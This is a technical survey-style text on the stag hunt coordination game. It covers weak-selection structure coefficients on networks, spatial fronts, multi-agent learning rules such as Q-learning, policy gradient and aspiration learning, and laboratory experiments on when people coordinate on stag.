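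The simplest network is a long circle, with a run of stag hunters next to a run of hare hunters. The last stag hunter earns R + S from her two neighbours, and the stag hunter behind her earns 2R. The first hare hunter earns T + P, and the one behind him earns 2P. If the first hare hunter dies, R + S competes with 2P for his place. If the last stag hunter dies, 2R competes with T + P for hers. Adding stag's leads in these two contests shows that weak selection moves the border in stag's favour if

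3R + S > T + 3P,

so σ = 3. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* confirms that the σ condition on a circle is also the condition for the border to move.

Under birth–death updating, a hunter reproduces and her offspring then replaces a random neighbour. The border moves only when one of the two hunters beside it reproduces, so the direction it tends to move depends on whether R + S exceeds T + P, which is again the condition for stag hunting to be risk dominant. The stag hunter at the border competes with her own partner, a hare hunter who has just received T from their game. Under death–birth updating, the competitors are two neighbours of an empty place, who often don't play each other. Hauert and Miękisz give this difference in how far partners and competitors overlap as the general reason the two rules differ so much on networks.

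Ellison's model also places the hunters in a circle, but they play best replies with rare mistakes, and in the hare-favouring game they all end up hunting hare. With death–birth updating on the same circle, selection favours stag, because σ = 3 is well above the threshold of 4/3.

For networks where everyone has k neighbours, σ follows from a known result about a simpler game. Suppose a cooperator pays 1 to give her partner a benefit v, and a defector pays nothing. The payoffs are R = v − 1, S = −1, T = v and P = 0. On large networks with death–birth updating, selection favours cooperators if v is greater than k. At v = k, the two sides of the σ condition must be equal, so σ(k − 1) − 1 = k and

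σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1).

In the hare-favouring game, selection favours stag only if σ is above 4/3. With four neighbours σ is 5/3, which is enough. With seven it is exactly 4/3, and with eight it is 9/7, slightly too small. In Skyrms's game, where a shared stag is worth 4 and a hare 3, σ must be above 3 for selection to favour stag. No such network provides that, and even a very long circle only produces a tie between stag and hare.

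*Relationships between dilemma strength and fixation properties in coevolutionary games* (2019) gives the exact value for N hunters as [(k + 1)N − 4k]/[(k − 1)N]. With four neighbours each (k = 4), the hare-favouring game therefore favours stag only when there are more than 16 hunters. If all hunters are neighbours, k is N − 1 and the formula reduces to (N − 2)/N.

Other update rules use the same network differently. The table includes values derived from Hisashi Ohtsuki and Martin Nowak's results for large random networks, as reproduced in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008). That paper appears to swap the labels for two of the rules.

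| Update rule | σ with k neighbours | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death–birth | (k + 1)/(k − 1) | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| Imitation, with the hunter's own payoff also competing | (k + 3)/(k + 1) | 1.40 | 1.22 |
| Comparison with one random neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Birth–death | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* proves that σ = 1 also holds when hunters judge their own results instead of copying their neighbours. The result covers a large class of networks and any number of hunters. Keeping hunters in fixed places on a network is therefore not enough by itself to favour stag.

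### How far weak selection can be trusted

The σ condition shows which action is favoured but not how strongly. Wang and colleagues provide an approximate formula for the strength of this advantage, which agreed with their simulations on square lattices. For the rescaled hare-favouring game with four neighbours, an even start and a selection strength of 0.01, the formula gives a 50.1 per cent chance of all stag with 25 hunters and about 56 per cent with 400. Stag is favoured in both populations, but in the smaller one the difference from an even chance would be almost impossible to observe.

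Networks in which some hunters have many more neighbours than others can also behave differently. In a star, one central hunter is connected to all the others, who have no other neighbours. The average number of neighbours is just under two, which would suggest a σ of about 3 or more, but Nowak, Tarnita and Antal report that σ is 1 under death–birth updating. Simulations suggest that the average works better when hunters have more similar numbers of neighbours. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) instead computes σ separately for each network, including 1.3 million random ones.

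*Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (McAvoy and Wakeley, 2020) extends the calculation to any fixed network and any positive mutation rate. It shows that one coefficient is no longer enough if payoffs depend on a hunter's position in the network, for example because she divides a fixed amount of food among her neighbours. The mutation rate can also change which action selection favours. In the paper's simulations of cooperation games, stronger selection gave qualitatively similar results, but the results for stag hunts on lattices are more sensitive to the strength of selection.

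### Simulations with strong selection

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez simulated 10,000 players across the whole usual range of T and S, in steps of 0.05. They compared lattices, where each player has four, six or eight neighbours, to random networks with the same number of neighbours. They ran each game 100 times, usually starting from an even mixture of the two actions.

They compared several copying rules. Under the replicator rule, a player looks at one random neighbour and copies her with a probability proportional to how much more that neighbour earned. Under the multiple replicator rule, the player checks all her neighbours at once. Under the Moran rule, players sometimes copy someone who did worse. Under unconditional imitation, a player always copies the neighbour with the highest payoff if it exceeds her own.

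| Update rule | Random networks | Lattices with six or eight neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator, multiple replicator | slightly more stag | much more stag |
| Moran | very little effect | somewhat more stag |
| Unconditional imitation | more stag | nearly all stag |

Lattices helped cooperation in the stag hunt under every update rule tested, and whether players updated together or one at a time made little difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, lattices helped noticeably only under unconditional imitation.

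In the simulations, the lattices with six and eight neighbours helped stag more than the one with four, contrary to the σ formulas. In those formulas, more neighbours never help stag, and it makes no difference whether a hunter's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. Roca and colleagues traced the discrepancy to clustering, the chance that two neighbours of a player are themselves neighbours. It is 0 on the lattice with four neighbours, 0.40 with six and 0.43 with eight. Rewiring a few links, which shortens distances across the network but preserves most of the clustering, left the outcomes almost unchanged.

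Clustering helps patches of stag hunters grow. A random starting mixture contains some places where stag hunters are common. They do well there, and their neighbours copy them. On a clustered lattice, a new stag hunter shares several stag-hunting neighbours with the one she copied, so she does well too and the patch keeps growing. Stag hunters elsewhere disappear early on. In one run with eight neighbours, T = 0.65 and S = −0.65, such patches grew until they covered the whole lattice, although a well-mixed population would have needed 65 per cent stag hunters at the start. Here T − S is 1.3, which is above the weak-selection limit for eight neighbours even under death–birth updating.

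Under unconditional imitation, a straight border decides most cases. With eight neighbours, a stag hunter at the border has five stag hunters and three hare hunters around her, and a hare hunter has the reverse. Stag advances if

5R + 3S > 3T + 5P,

or T − S < 5/3 on the map. With six neighbours the comparison is 4R + 2S against 2T + 4P, and the limit is 2. The whole interior of the usual stag-hunt square satisfies the second condition, and all but an eighteenth of it satisfies the first. As long as the starting mixture contains a small block of stag hunters, the initial share hardly matters. With eight neighbours, a block of two by three is enough. Under the replicator rule the initial share still matters, although the lattice helped stag from each of the three shares tested.

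Roca and colleagues used the Fermi rule to vary the intensity of selection. With strong selection, the results resembled those of the replicator rule. As selection weakened, the lattice's effect shrank, because players copied their neighbours almost at random and the patches no longer held together. The weak-selection formulas therefore describe the conditions under which lattices help stag least. Roca and colleagues doubt that general laws will cover many practical cases, and recommend modelling the particular game, network and way of learning.

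### Travelling fronts

Hofbauer's model of hunters along a line uses continuous space instead of a lattice, as Hutson and Vickers had done for evolutionary games in the early 1990s. A short calculation shows why the action with the larger deviation loss advances in this model.

Let x be the share of stag hunters at position y and m the rate at which hunters spread out. Adding random movement to the replicator equation gives

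∂x/∂t = m ∂²x/∂y² + x(1 − x)[(a + b)x − b].

Suppose everyone far to the left hunts stag and everyone far to the right hunts hare. The border between them settles into a fixed shape X that moves to the right at some speed v, so that x = X(y − vt). Substituting this into the equation gives

−vX′ = mX″ + X(1 − X)[(a + b)X − b].

Now multiply both sides by X′ and integrate across the whole line. The movement term becomes m(X′)²/2 evaluated at the two ends, where X is flat, so it vanishes. What remains is

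v ∫ (X′)² dz = ∫ x(1 − x)[(a + b)x − b] dx = (a − b)/12,

where z = y − vt and the second integral runs from 0 to 1. The integral on the left is positive, so v has the same sign as a − b, and the front stands still when a = b.

For this equation the shape of the front is a known S-shaped curve, which also gives the speed:

v = (a − b) √(m / (2(a + b))).

With m = 1, stag advances at 0.71 in the stag-favouring game and retreats at 0.41 in the hare-favouring game.

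In two dimensions, the edge of a large round patch of radius r advances at roughly v − m/r, slower than a flat front's speed v, because hunters at the edge have slightly more neighbours playing the other action than their own. A patch of stag hunters must therefore exceed a certain size to spread, even in the stag-favouring game. In the balanced game, isolated patches of either action shrink.

In continuous space, the border's speed does not depend on R − P because stag hunters and hare hunters at the same point meet the same mix of partners, whereas those on either side of a lattice border meet different mixes. With eight neighbours, the border condition for unconditional imitation is equivalent to 3(a − b) + 2(R − P) > 0, so the higher payoff from hunting stag together can make up for stag's smaller deviation loss. In the hare-favouring game, stag hunting therefore spreads across a straight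 border on that lattice, while hare hunting spreads in continuous space.

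## Individual learners: exploration, small samples and gradients

Two hunters who only meet each other can also learn to coordinate, each from their own results. Most simple learning rules depend only on the deviation losses a and b, as the population models with random meetings did. Some rules also depend on how much more the hunters get when both hunt stag than when both hunt hare, because the learner considers how her partner's choice affects her payoff, or how her choice affects his.

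### Learners who never stop exploring

In Q-learning, a standard method in computer science, a learner keeps a score for each action and moves it a little towards the payoff she gets each time she tries that action. In the smoothed version, she usually picks the action with the higher score but keeps trying the other. Her odds of choosing stag over hare are exp(Δ/η), where Δ is stag's score minus hare's and η measures how much she explores. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, worked out where two such learners end up if each averages her payoffs over many rounds between updates.

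If her partner hunts stag with probability y, her own probability x changes at the rate

x′ = x(1 − x)[(a + b)y − b − η ln(x/(1 − x))].

The first part in the brackets is stag's payoff lead, as in the replicator equation. The last part pulls her back towards choosing at random. Two learners with the same payoffs and the same η must come to rest at the same probability, because the one who hunted stag more often would be facing the partner who hunted it less and would have less reason to. The rest-point condition is therefore

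(a + b)x − b = η ln(x/(1 − x)).

The logit rule has the same rest points in a large population if η stays fixed. Economists call them quantal response equilibria. Kianercy and Galstyan show that for any η above zero the learners always settle at one of them and never cycle, and they think the cycles described in an earlier report were actually slow convergence.

When a = b, choosing at random (x = 1/2) is always a rest point. Near one half, stag's lead rises with x at the rate 2a, and the pull towards randomness rises at the rate 4η. If η is below a/2, the lead grows faster than the pull, so one half is unstable and there is a stable state on each side of it. In the balanced example, where a = 1, learners in these two states hunt stag 98 and 2 per cent of the time at η = 0.25, 86 and 14 per cent at η = 0.4, and 62 and 38 per cent at η = 0.49. At η = 0.5 the two states merge at one half. Mathematicians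 call this a pitchfork bifurcation, after the shape of the graph.

Pangallo and colleagues prove the same result for experience-weighted attraction learning, a wider family of rules that includes learning from one's own payoffs and learning from beliefs about the partner. Their counterpart of η is the learner's forgetting rate divided by her sensitivity to payoffs.

When the losses differ, only the state near the risk-dominant equilibrium persists at every η. The table lists the rest points for the hare-favouring example as probabilities of hunting stag.

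| η | Stable state near stag | Threshold between them | Stable state near hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 69% | almost 0% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 73% | almost 0% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 81% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | none | none | 0.7% |
| 1 | none | none | 20% |

As η rises, the stag state falls and the threshold rises until they meet at 88 per cent, when η is about 0.32, and both disappear. Learners who were hunting stag almost nine times in ten then drift down to hare. They don't settle anywhere on the way, because between one half and x* hare has the higher payoff and the pull towards randomness also lowers x.

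In the stag-favouring example, the hare state disappears at an η of about 0.28. The stag hunt that Kianercy and Galstyan use, with payoffs of 6, 0, 3 and 2, also favours stag. Its losses are 3 and 2, and its hare state disappears at an η of about 0.73.

Pangallo and colleagues consider a game in which both players get 6 if they choose the first action, 1 if they choose the second, and 0 if they differ. The learners settle only near the first outcome, which Pangallo and colleagues find reasonable because it is clearly the preferred one. But this result depends on the losses, which are 6 and 1, rather than on the higher payoff. Subtracting 6 from both payoffs in the first column would make the second outcome the better one without changing the losses or where the learners settle.

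### Raising exploration and lowering it again

Programmers often let a learning algorithm explore a lot at first, or in cycles, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor choice. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, show what this can do in a stag hunt. Suppose two learners in the hare-favouring game are hunting stag with η = 0.1. If η rises slowly to 0.4, the stag state disappears and they move to hare. When η falls back to 0.1, the stag state exists again, but the learners are now far below the threshold and stay with hare. (A short burst of exploration may do no harm, provided it ends before they cross the threshold.)

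The stag hunt in their simulations has payoffs of 3, 0, 2 and 1.5, so the losses are 1 and 1.5 and the threshold is 60 per cent. Learners who began near stag ended at hare after one cycle of exploration. Only one of them needs to explore heavily for this to happen. She then hunts stag about half the time, which is below the threshold, so her partner's best reply is hare. By the time she explores less, he is hunting hare, so hare is her best reply too.

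In a game that favours stag, the same cycle moves learners from hare to stag. On the diagonal, high exploration brings them to one half, and which way they go when η falls again depends on small accidents. The outcome of a cycle of exploration therefore depends on risk dominance, and R − P affects only how much the learners gain or lose. In the hare-favouring game, each ends up with 2 instead of 5. With payoffs of 102, 0, 101 and 2, which have the same losses, the stag state disappears at the same η and each ends up with 2 instead of 102. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that exploration can produce arbitrarily large gains and losses.

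They also prove that a learner's regret under this rule stays below a constant in every game, if we count exploration itself as worth something. Regret is how much more she could have earned in total by sticking to the best fixed strategy in hindsight, taking her partner's past behaviour as given. Bounded regret therefore doesn't ensure that two learners hunt stag. If both have moved to hare, they have little regret, since neither would have gained by hunting stag alone.

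The timing of exploration matters more when the players prefer different equilibria, as in the game usually called *battle of the sexes*. Leonardos and Piliouras find that the outcome of this game depends on when and how much each player explores. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) gives an example in which the first player gets 10 at one equilibrium and 5 at the other, the second gets 2 and 4, and both get nothing if they mismatch. The product of the losses is 20 at each equilibrium, so neither is risk-dominant. The players start near the equilibrium where they get 5 and 4. The first player then raises her exploration while the second keeps his fixed. After she lowers it again, she chooses her other action 99.7 per cent of the time, and the players have moved to the equilibrium she prefers, which also has the higher total payoff.

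### Acting on a small sample

Besides exploration, poor information is a source of noise, as when a newcomer looks at what a few hunters are doing and picks the best reply to that. Arigapudi and colleagues prove that if all newcomers observe the same number of hunters, two or more, no mixture of stag and hare hunters can be stable. If some newcomers observe few hunters and others observe many, a mixture can often be stable.

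In the hare-favouring game, for example, suppose a share θ of newcomers observe two hunters each, while the rest observe so many that they know x almost exactly. Hare is the best reply to one stag hunter and one hare hunter, so newcomers who observe two hunters choose stag only if both of those hunters did. The well-informed newcomers choose stag whenever x is above 2/3.

Suppose we start above that level, and let y = 1 − x be the share of hare hunters. The only newcomers who choose hare are those who observed two people and saw at least one hare hunter. They make up θ(2y − y²) of all newcomers. When y is tiny, this is about 2θy, so hare hunters increase if θ is above one half. They stop increasing when

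θ(2y − y²) = y, or y = 2 − 1/θ.

With θ = 0.55, that happens when 18 per cent of the population hunts hare. The population stays there, and about 30 per cent of pairs are mismatched. The average payoff is 4.0, compared with 5 when everyone hunts stag and 2 when everyone hunts hare.

The range of θ that allows this is narrow. If less than half of newcomers rely on two observations, a population that starts with more than two thirds hunting stag goes to all stag. If more than 60 per cent do, hare hunters pass one third of the population, the well-informed newcomers switch to hare as well, and everyone ends up hunting it. Adding poorly informed newcomers therefore first reduces the share of stag hunters at the stag equilibrium and then eliminates that equilibrium. All hare stays stable throughout. In a stag-favouring game, small samples weaken the hare equilibrium instead. Arigapudi and colleagues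 show that a population can be drawn to miscoordination from almost every starting point only if the players disagree about which outcome they prefer, and players in a symmetric stag hunt can't disagree about this.

The existence result covers every ratio of losses except equal losses (a = b). In that case, the best reply to a sample is whatever most people in it did. If newcomers toss a coin when their sample is tied, a larger sample can only make them more likely to follow the majority in the population, so no combination of sample sizes produces a stable mixture.

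Arigapudi and colleagues suggest that a steady supply of beginners could maintain the number of hunters who rely on two observations, even if experienced hunters learn to take more, as in a housing market where first-time buyers meet professional investors. Hunters may also keep relying on two observations because people tend to trust small samples too much. The same effect appears with the logit rule. If everyone has the same η, a stable mixture requires implausibly high noise, but if some people's choices are much noisier than others', moderate noise is enough.

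### Gradient learners

Many learning programs adjust their behaviour in whatever direction would raise their expected payoff fastest. This method is called policy gradient. Let a hunter's probability of stag be p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), where θ is now the number she adjusts, and let her partner's probability be q. Her expected payoff changes with θ at the rate

p(1 − p)[(a + b)q − b],

so a plain gradient learner also responds only to the deviation losses.

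*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) compares plain policy gradient with Meta-MAPG, whose learners take account of how both players will learn in the next few steps. Pairs of learners started from each point on a 21 by 21 grid of p and q. Plain policy gradient led to stag from 27.0 per cent of the starting points, and Meta-MAPG from 42.6 per cent. Switching to Meta-MAPG changed the outcome to stag at 72 points, most of them near the border between the two basins, and changed it away from stag at none.

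The paper doesn't give the payoffs of its stag hunt, so the game's position on the T–S plane is unknown. Plain policy gradient treats the two actions alike, so with equal losses each basin would cover half the grid. A stag basin of 27 per cent suggests that hare is risk-dominant, but it doesn't show by how much.

Shcherbinin and colleagues separated two parts of the method, one that accounts for how a learner's present behaviour affects her own later learning and one that accounts for how it affects her partner's. They ran each version 100 times.

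| Learners take account of | Reached stag | Cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 27% | 8% |
| their own later learning | 27% | 8% |
| their partner's later learning | 42% | 32% |
| both | 42% | 37% |

All of the gain in the stag hunt comes from anticipating the partner. A simplified calculation, with only one future step by the partner, shows why this can favour stag. His next move towards stag is larger if she hunts stag more often, because his own payoff lead rises with p. She therefore gains from raising p if she is better off when he hunts stag. Her payoff changes with q at the rate

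p(R − S) + (1 − p)(T − P).

 

This is positive in every stag hunt with T at least P, so in those games anticipating the partner always pushes her towards stag. It also depends on more than the deviation losses. The rate is 2 + 3p in the hare-favouring game but 3p − 2 in the diagonal form of that game, which has the same losses. In the diagonal form, a learner who hunts stag less than two thirds of the time is therefore pushed towards hare. Plain gradient learners would behave identically in the two games.

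When Shcherbinin and colleagues increased the weight on the correction from 0 to 5, the share of starting points that led to stag rose from 29.8 to 62.8 per cent. They also tested whether larger steps alone explain Meta-MAPG's advantage, but plain policy gradient with steps of matching size reached stag from only 27.2 per cent of starting points, compared with 43.3 per cent for Meta-MAPG.

The correction doesn't vanish at an equilibrium, so it shifts the point where the learners settle. Phasing it out once they are in the right basin avoids this. In 80 runs, learners who phased it out reached stag 42.5 per cent of the time, compared with 41.25 per cent for those who kept it, so phasing it out preserved the gain.

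The evidence from larger problems is weak. In a cooking game where two cooks on opposite sides of a counter must work together, neural networks that anticipated their partner had the highest average score, 4.77 against 3.10 for the ordinary method. But the median was zero for both, and one of the 25 runs scored 117, which accounts for nearly all of the 4.77 average.

### Learning from satisfaction

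A learner who knows nothing about her partner can also respond to payoff levels by comparing her current payoff with what she is used to. Chasparis (2025) studies such a rule in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A*. After each round, a player becomes more likely to repeat the action she has just taken. If her payoff u is at least as high as her aspiration level ρ, the increase is proportional to u. Otherwise, it is proportional to the larger of u − c(ρ − u) and a small minimum h. Her aspiration level slowly follows her payoffs, and she occasionally picks an action at random.

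The stag hunt in the paper has R = 5, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 4. Since T is below P, the game falls outside the strict definition. The losses are 2 and 3, so hare is risk-dominant. The game lies at (−1, −3) on the T–S plane.

Take c = 1 and h = 0.1, and suppose two players are used to hunting hare and expect 4. If one tries stag alone, she gets 1 and reinforces stag only at the minimum strength, so she barely moves towards it. If both happen to hunt stag, they get 5 each and reinforce it at full strength. Now suppose two players are used to hunting stag and expect 5. If both hunt hare, they get 4 each, which disappoints them, so they reinforce hare with a strength of only 3. Under this rule, players thus compare R with P by remembering what they used to get.

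This comparison helps stag but doesn't guarantee that stag wins. A player who alone switches from stag to hare gets 3 and reinforces hare with a strength of 1, ten times as much as a lone stag hunter reinforces stag. Chasparis proves that when random choices become very rare, the players spend almost all their time in states where each keeps repeating one action. The theorem doesn't determine how they divide that time between stag and hare. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) addresses that question for games in which players can reach an equilibrium from any outcome through a series of individual improvements. It reduces the search for the stochastically stable states to an optimisation problem on the graph of possible moves.

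### Valuing the partner's payoff

Suppose a hunter values her partner's payoff as well as her own, with a weight w between 0 and 1. If she leaves a partner who is hunting stag, she now also minds that his payoff falls from R to S. If she hunts stag while he hunts hare, she takes some comfort in his getting T instead of P. Her deviation losses become

a + w(R − S) and b − w(T − P).

In the hare-favouring game, the deviation losses are 1 + 5w and 2 − 2w. They are equal at w = 1/7, so stag becomes risk-dominant if both hunters value each other's payoff at more than a seventh of their own. With w = 1/2, the threshold falls to 22 per cent. Any of the learning rules above can use these adjusted payoffs, and a rule that responds only to deviation losses then responds indirectly to how each hunter's choice affects the other's payoff.

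One seventh is also the ratio of the two average effects calculated earlier for this game. Switching to stag lowers a hunter's own payoff by 0.5 on average and raises her partner's by 3.5.

One hunter who cares about her partner may be enough to make stag risk-dominant. If only she gives weight w to her partner's payoff, the products of the two players' losses are 1 + 5w for stag and 2(2 − 2w) for hare, so stag is risk-dominant when w is above one third. She takes a risk on his behalf, because if he keeps hunting hare, she gets nothing while he gets 4.

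### When sensitivity to payoffs evolves

*Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2026) lets the noise in a learner's choices evolve, whereas in the models so far it was fixed or under someone's control. Two players play a game repeatedly, and from time to time one of them compares her payoff with what the other action would have earned. She switches with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βg)), where g is the gain from switching and β is her sensitivity to payoffs. At β = 0 she switches with probability 1/2, and at a very high β she almost always takes the better action. Players with a higher average payoff leave more offspring, who inherit their β with occasional small changes.

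If both players have the same β, the long-run shares of time they spend at both stag, at each of the two mismatches and at both hare are in the proportions

exp(aβ) : 1 : 1 : exp(bβ).

More sensitive players therefore spend less time mismatched and more time at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Whether this makes them better off depends on which equilibrium is risk-dominant, as the average payoffs in two of the example games show.

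| β of both players | Hare-favouring | Stag-favouring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 4.99 |

In the hare-favouring game, two players who toss coins do better than two who respond carefully to their payoffs.

Couto and colleagues find that sensitivity always rises at first from zero. In stag hunts where stag is risk-dominant, it keeps rising, which benefits both players. In some where hare is risk-dominant, it rises to a certain level, a β of about 3 in their example, and then the population splits in two. One group evolves towards choosing almost at random, while the other becomes ever more sensitive and responds to whatever its partners do.

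The erratic players survive because they sometimes hunt stag when hare would give them more. An erratic player's sensitive partner soon switches to stag too, and both then get the higher payoff for a while. Two sensitive players would have stayed with hare. The average payoff falls while sensitivity is rising and recovers after the population splits into the two types.

Couto and colleagues also tried four other learning rules. The details differ, but under each rule sensitivity stops at a finite level in some games, most often those with more than one equilibrium.

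In this model, the deviation losses determine how players with given sensitivities behave, but the players' full payoffs determine how many offspring they have. Raising R and T by the same amount would not change how those players behave, but it would make a partner who hunts stag more valuable, so it could change which sensitivities evolve.

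## What people do in stag hunt experiments

Most of the learning rules covered so far make two testable predictions. First, a group should move towards all stag if its initial share of stag hunters is above x*, and towards all hare if it is below. Second, changing R − P should make no difference if the deviation losses stay the same. In experiments, the first prediction holds fairly well. The second holds less well, partly because R − P affects what people choose before they have learned anything.

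### Eight experiments on one scale

Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight experiments in which 970 people played a stag hunt repeatedly, with changing partners and without talking first. Straub (1995), Clark and colleagues (2001) and Schmidt and colleagues (2003) never paired the same two people twice. Russell Cooper and colleagues (1992) paired each person with every other person twice. Duffy and Feltovich (2002) assigned each person one of two roles and paired them with everyone in the other role. Feltovich and colleagues (2012) re-paired people at random. Two other studies also re-paired people at random, in groups of eight: Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck's *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (2001) and Dubois, Willinger and Van Nguyen's *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*.

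The table shifts and rescales the payoffs so that a lone stag hunter gets 0. Round 8 is the last round that all eight experiments reached.

| R, S, T, P | a, b | x* | Subjects | Stag, round 1 | Stag, round 8 | Experimenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0.33 | 10 | 90% | 100% | Straub |
| 2, 0, 0, 1 | 2, 1 | 0.33 | 96 | 91% | 96% | Feltovich and colleagues |
| 2, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 90 | 69% | 90% | Schmidt and colleagues; Straub |
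| 7, 0, 6, 2 | 1, 2 | 0.67 | 10 | 90% | 90% | Straub |
| 16, 0, 11, 11 | 5, 11 | 0.69 | 90 | 73% | 53% | Feltovich and colleagues |
| 4, 0, 3, 3 | 1, 3 | 0.75 | 110 | 60% | 56% | Duffy and Feltovich; Schmidt and colleagues; Straub |
| 5, 0, 4, 3 | 1, 3 | 0.75 | 40 | 47% | 20% | Schmidt and colleagues |
| 10, 0, 7, 9 | 3, 9 | 0.75 | 20 | 50% | 0% | Clark and colleagues |
| 45, 0, 42, 12 | 3, 12 | 0.80 | 128 | 75% | 71% | Battalio and colleagues; Dubois and colleagues |
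| 45, 0, 40, 20 | 5, 20 | 0.80 | 64 | 70% | 55% | Battalio and colleagues |
| 45, 0, 35, 40 | 10, 40 | 0.80 | 64 | 53% | 31% | Battalio and colleagues |
| 20, 0, 17, 12 | 3, 12 | 0.80 | 128 | 72% | 55% | Dubois and colleagues |
| 5, 0, 4, 4 | 1, 4 | 0.80 | 80 | 41% | 13% | Russell Cooper and colleagues; Clark and colleagues; Straub |
| 10, 0, 9, 7 | 1, 7 | 0.88 | 40 | 52% | 0% | Clark and colleagues |

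In the game with equal losses, 69 per cent of players chose stag in the first round, although hare had the higher worst-case payoff. By round 8, at least 70 per cent chose stag in each of the nine sessions. A process that used only the losses and treated the two actions alike would not have favoured stag at the start.

The game with payoffs of 7, 0, 6 and 2 has the same losses as the hare-favouring example. Only ten people played it, and nine of them chose stag. More people played Skyrms's game, in which a shared stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3. The average share of players choosing stag hardly changed, but in round 8 the share ranged from nobody to everybody across the eight sessions.

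### Sixteen games at once

Stag was risk-dominant in only two of the earlier sets of payoffs, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment with more variety. They fixed R at 90 and P at 60, and combined four values of T (25, 45, 65 and 85) with four of S (10, 20, 30 and 40). R − P was therefore always 30, and only the losses varied. In each of 15 rounds, 70 students saw all 16 games on one screen and played them all with one partner, whom they had not met before. One randomly chosen game from one round determined their pay, at $35 per 100 points.

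Each cell gives the threshold, then the percentage choosing stag in the first and last rounds.

| | b = 20 | b = 30 | b = 40 | b = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a = 65** | 0.24: 84 → 97 | 0.32: 81 → 96 | 0.38: 73 → 91 | 0.43: 63 → 57 |
| **a = 45** | 0.31: 84 → 96 | 0.40: 74 → 80 | 0.47: 59 → 40 | 0.53: 43 → 19 |
| **a = 25** | 0.44: 73 → 84 | 0.55: 56 → 36 | 0.62: 47 → 20 | 0.67: 44 → 10 |
| **a = 5** | 0.80: 60 → 50 | 0.86: 51 → 21 | 0.89: 39 → 11 | 0.91: 40 → 9 |

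Players choose stag more often when a is higher and less often when b is higher, and both effects grow with experience. The size of stag's basin of attraction, 1 − x*, therefore predicts behaviour better than just knowing whether it exceeds one half. In these experiments, the basin's size made a large difference among games where stag is risk-dominant but little difference among games where hare is.

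Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to hunt stag. Several sessions in the earlier experiments reached 100 per cent stag in games where hare was risk-dominant. In the new game with losses of 45 and 40, only 40 per cent chose stag in the last round, even though it is risk-dominant. In the game with losses of 65 and 50, one session rose above 90 per cent stag while another fell below 20.

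The second half of that conclusion depends heavily on the unusual screen. Two further groups each played only one of the 16 games, again for 15 rounds with a new partner each time. The 66 people who played the game with losses of 45 and 30 chose stag more often than people had when it was one of 16 games. So did the 68 people who played the game with losses of 25 and 40, where stag rose to high levels even though hare was risk-dominant. In the two earlier games where stag was risk-dominant, each also played as the only game, at least 96 per cent of people chose stag by round 8.

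When Dal Bó and colleagues added three intermediate actions to each of the two single games, people behaved much as they had with two actions, so the larger number of options doesn't seem to be what kept people from choosing stag more often. In the first round, people chose stag more often in a game if the games next to it on the screen had larger stag basins, but this effect was no longer statistically significant by the last round.

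A single game also provides evidence against sufficiency. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports that only half of the subjects chose the action belonging to the equilibrium that was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. The paper proposes a modified version of risk dominance to explain this. A maximin player would also choose hare in a game like the stag-favouring example, where both criteria favour stag.

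### First choices and later drift

In 13 of the 16 games in the new experiment, the average share of stag moved away from the threshold x*, as predicted. It rose where the first-round share was above x* and fell where it was below. In the other three games, the share started above the threshold but fell. One of these, with losses of 25 and 30, started only about one percentage point above it, but the game with losses of 65 and 50 started 19 points above. In the earlier experiments, the share had moved in the predicted direction by round 8 in 12 of the 14 games. It didn't move in one, and in the other it fell from 73 per cent to 53, although the threshold was 69.

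All four wrong moves were towards hare. An average can combine sessions that moved in opposite directions, so these cases don't show that any single group crossed its threshold. But if the sessions varied only by chance, we would expect some of the wrong moves to be towards stag.

In *Coordination in stag hunt games*, Silva (2024) pooled ten experiments on games where hare was risk-dominant or tied with stag. On average, 61 per cent of players chose stag in the first round and 37 per cent in the last. At least half the players chose stag at the start in 77 per cent of the 182 sessions, and at least half chose hare at the end in 71 per cent. In almost a fifth of the sessions, at least 80 per cent of players were still choosing stag at the end. The session count includes several entries for the same people when they played several games at once.

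Every game in Silva's sample has a threshold of one half or more, so many groups began below it, where hare is the better choice. The decline therefore doesn't mean that experience teaches people to avoid stag in general. In games where stag is risk-dominant, the same first-round optimism usually puts a group above the threshold, and stag play then increases with experience.

### The same threshold with different stakes

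Battalio and colleagues designed three games with the same threshold of 0.8 but different scales, with a + b equal to 15, 25 and 50 in the units of the table. They assigned 64 people to each game, in groups of eight that played for 75 rounds. A larger a + b gives people a stronger reason to choose the best reply. Most groups started below 80 per cent stag, where the best reply is hare, so a larger a + b should push them towards hare.

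The round-8 figures fit this. Stag's share was 71 per cent in the first game (including 64 people from the experiment by Dubois and colleagues), 55 per cent in the second and 31 per cent in the third. But R − P changed along with the scale of the losses, falling from 33 to 25 to 5, so people in the third game had much less to gain from reaching stag together.

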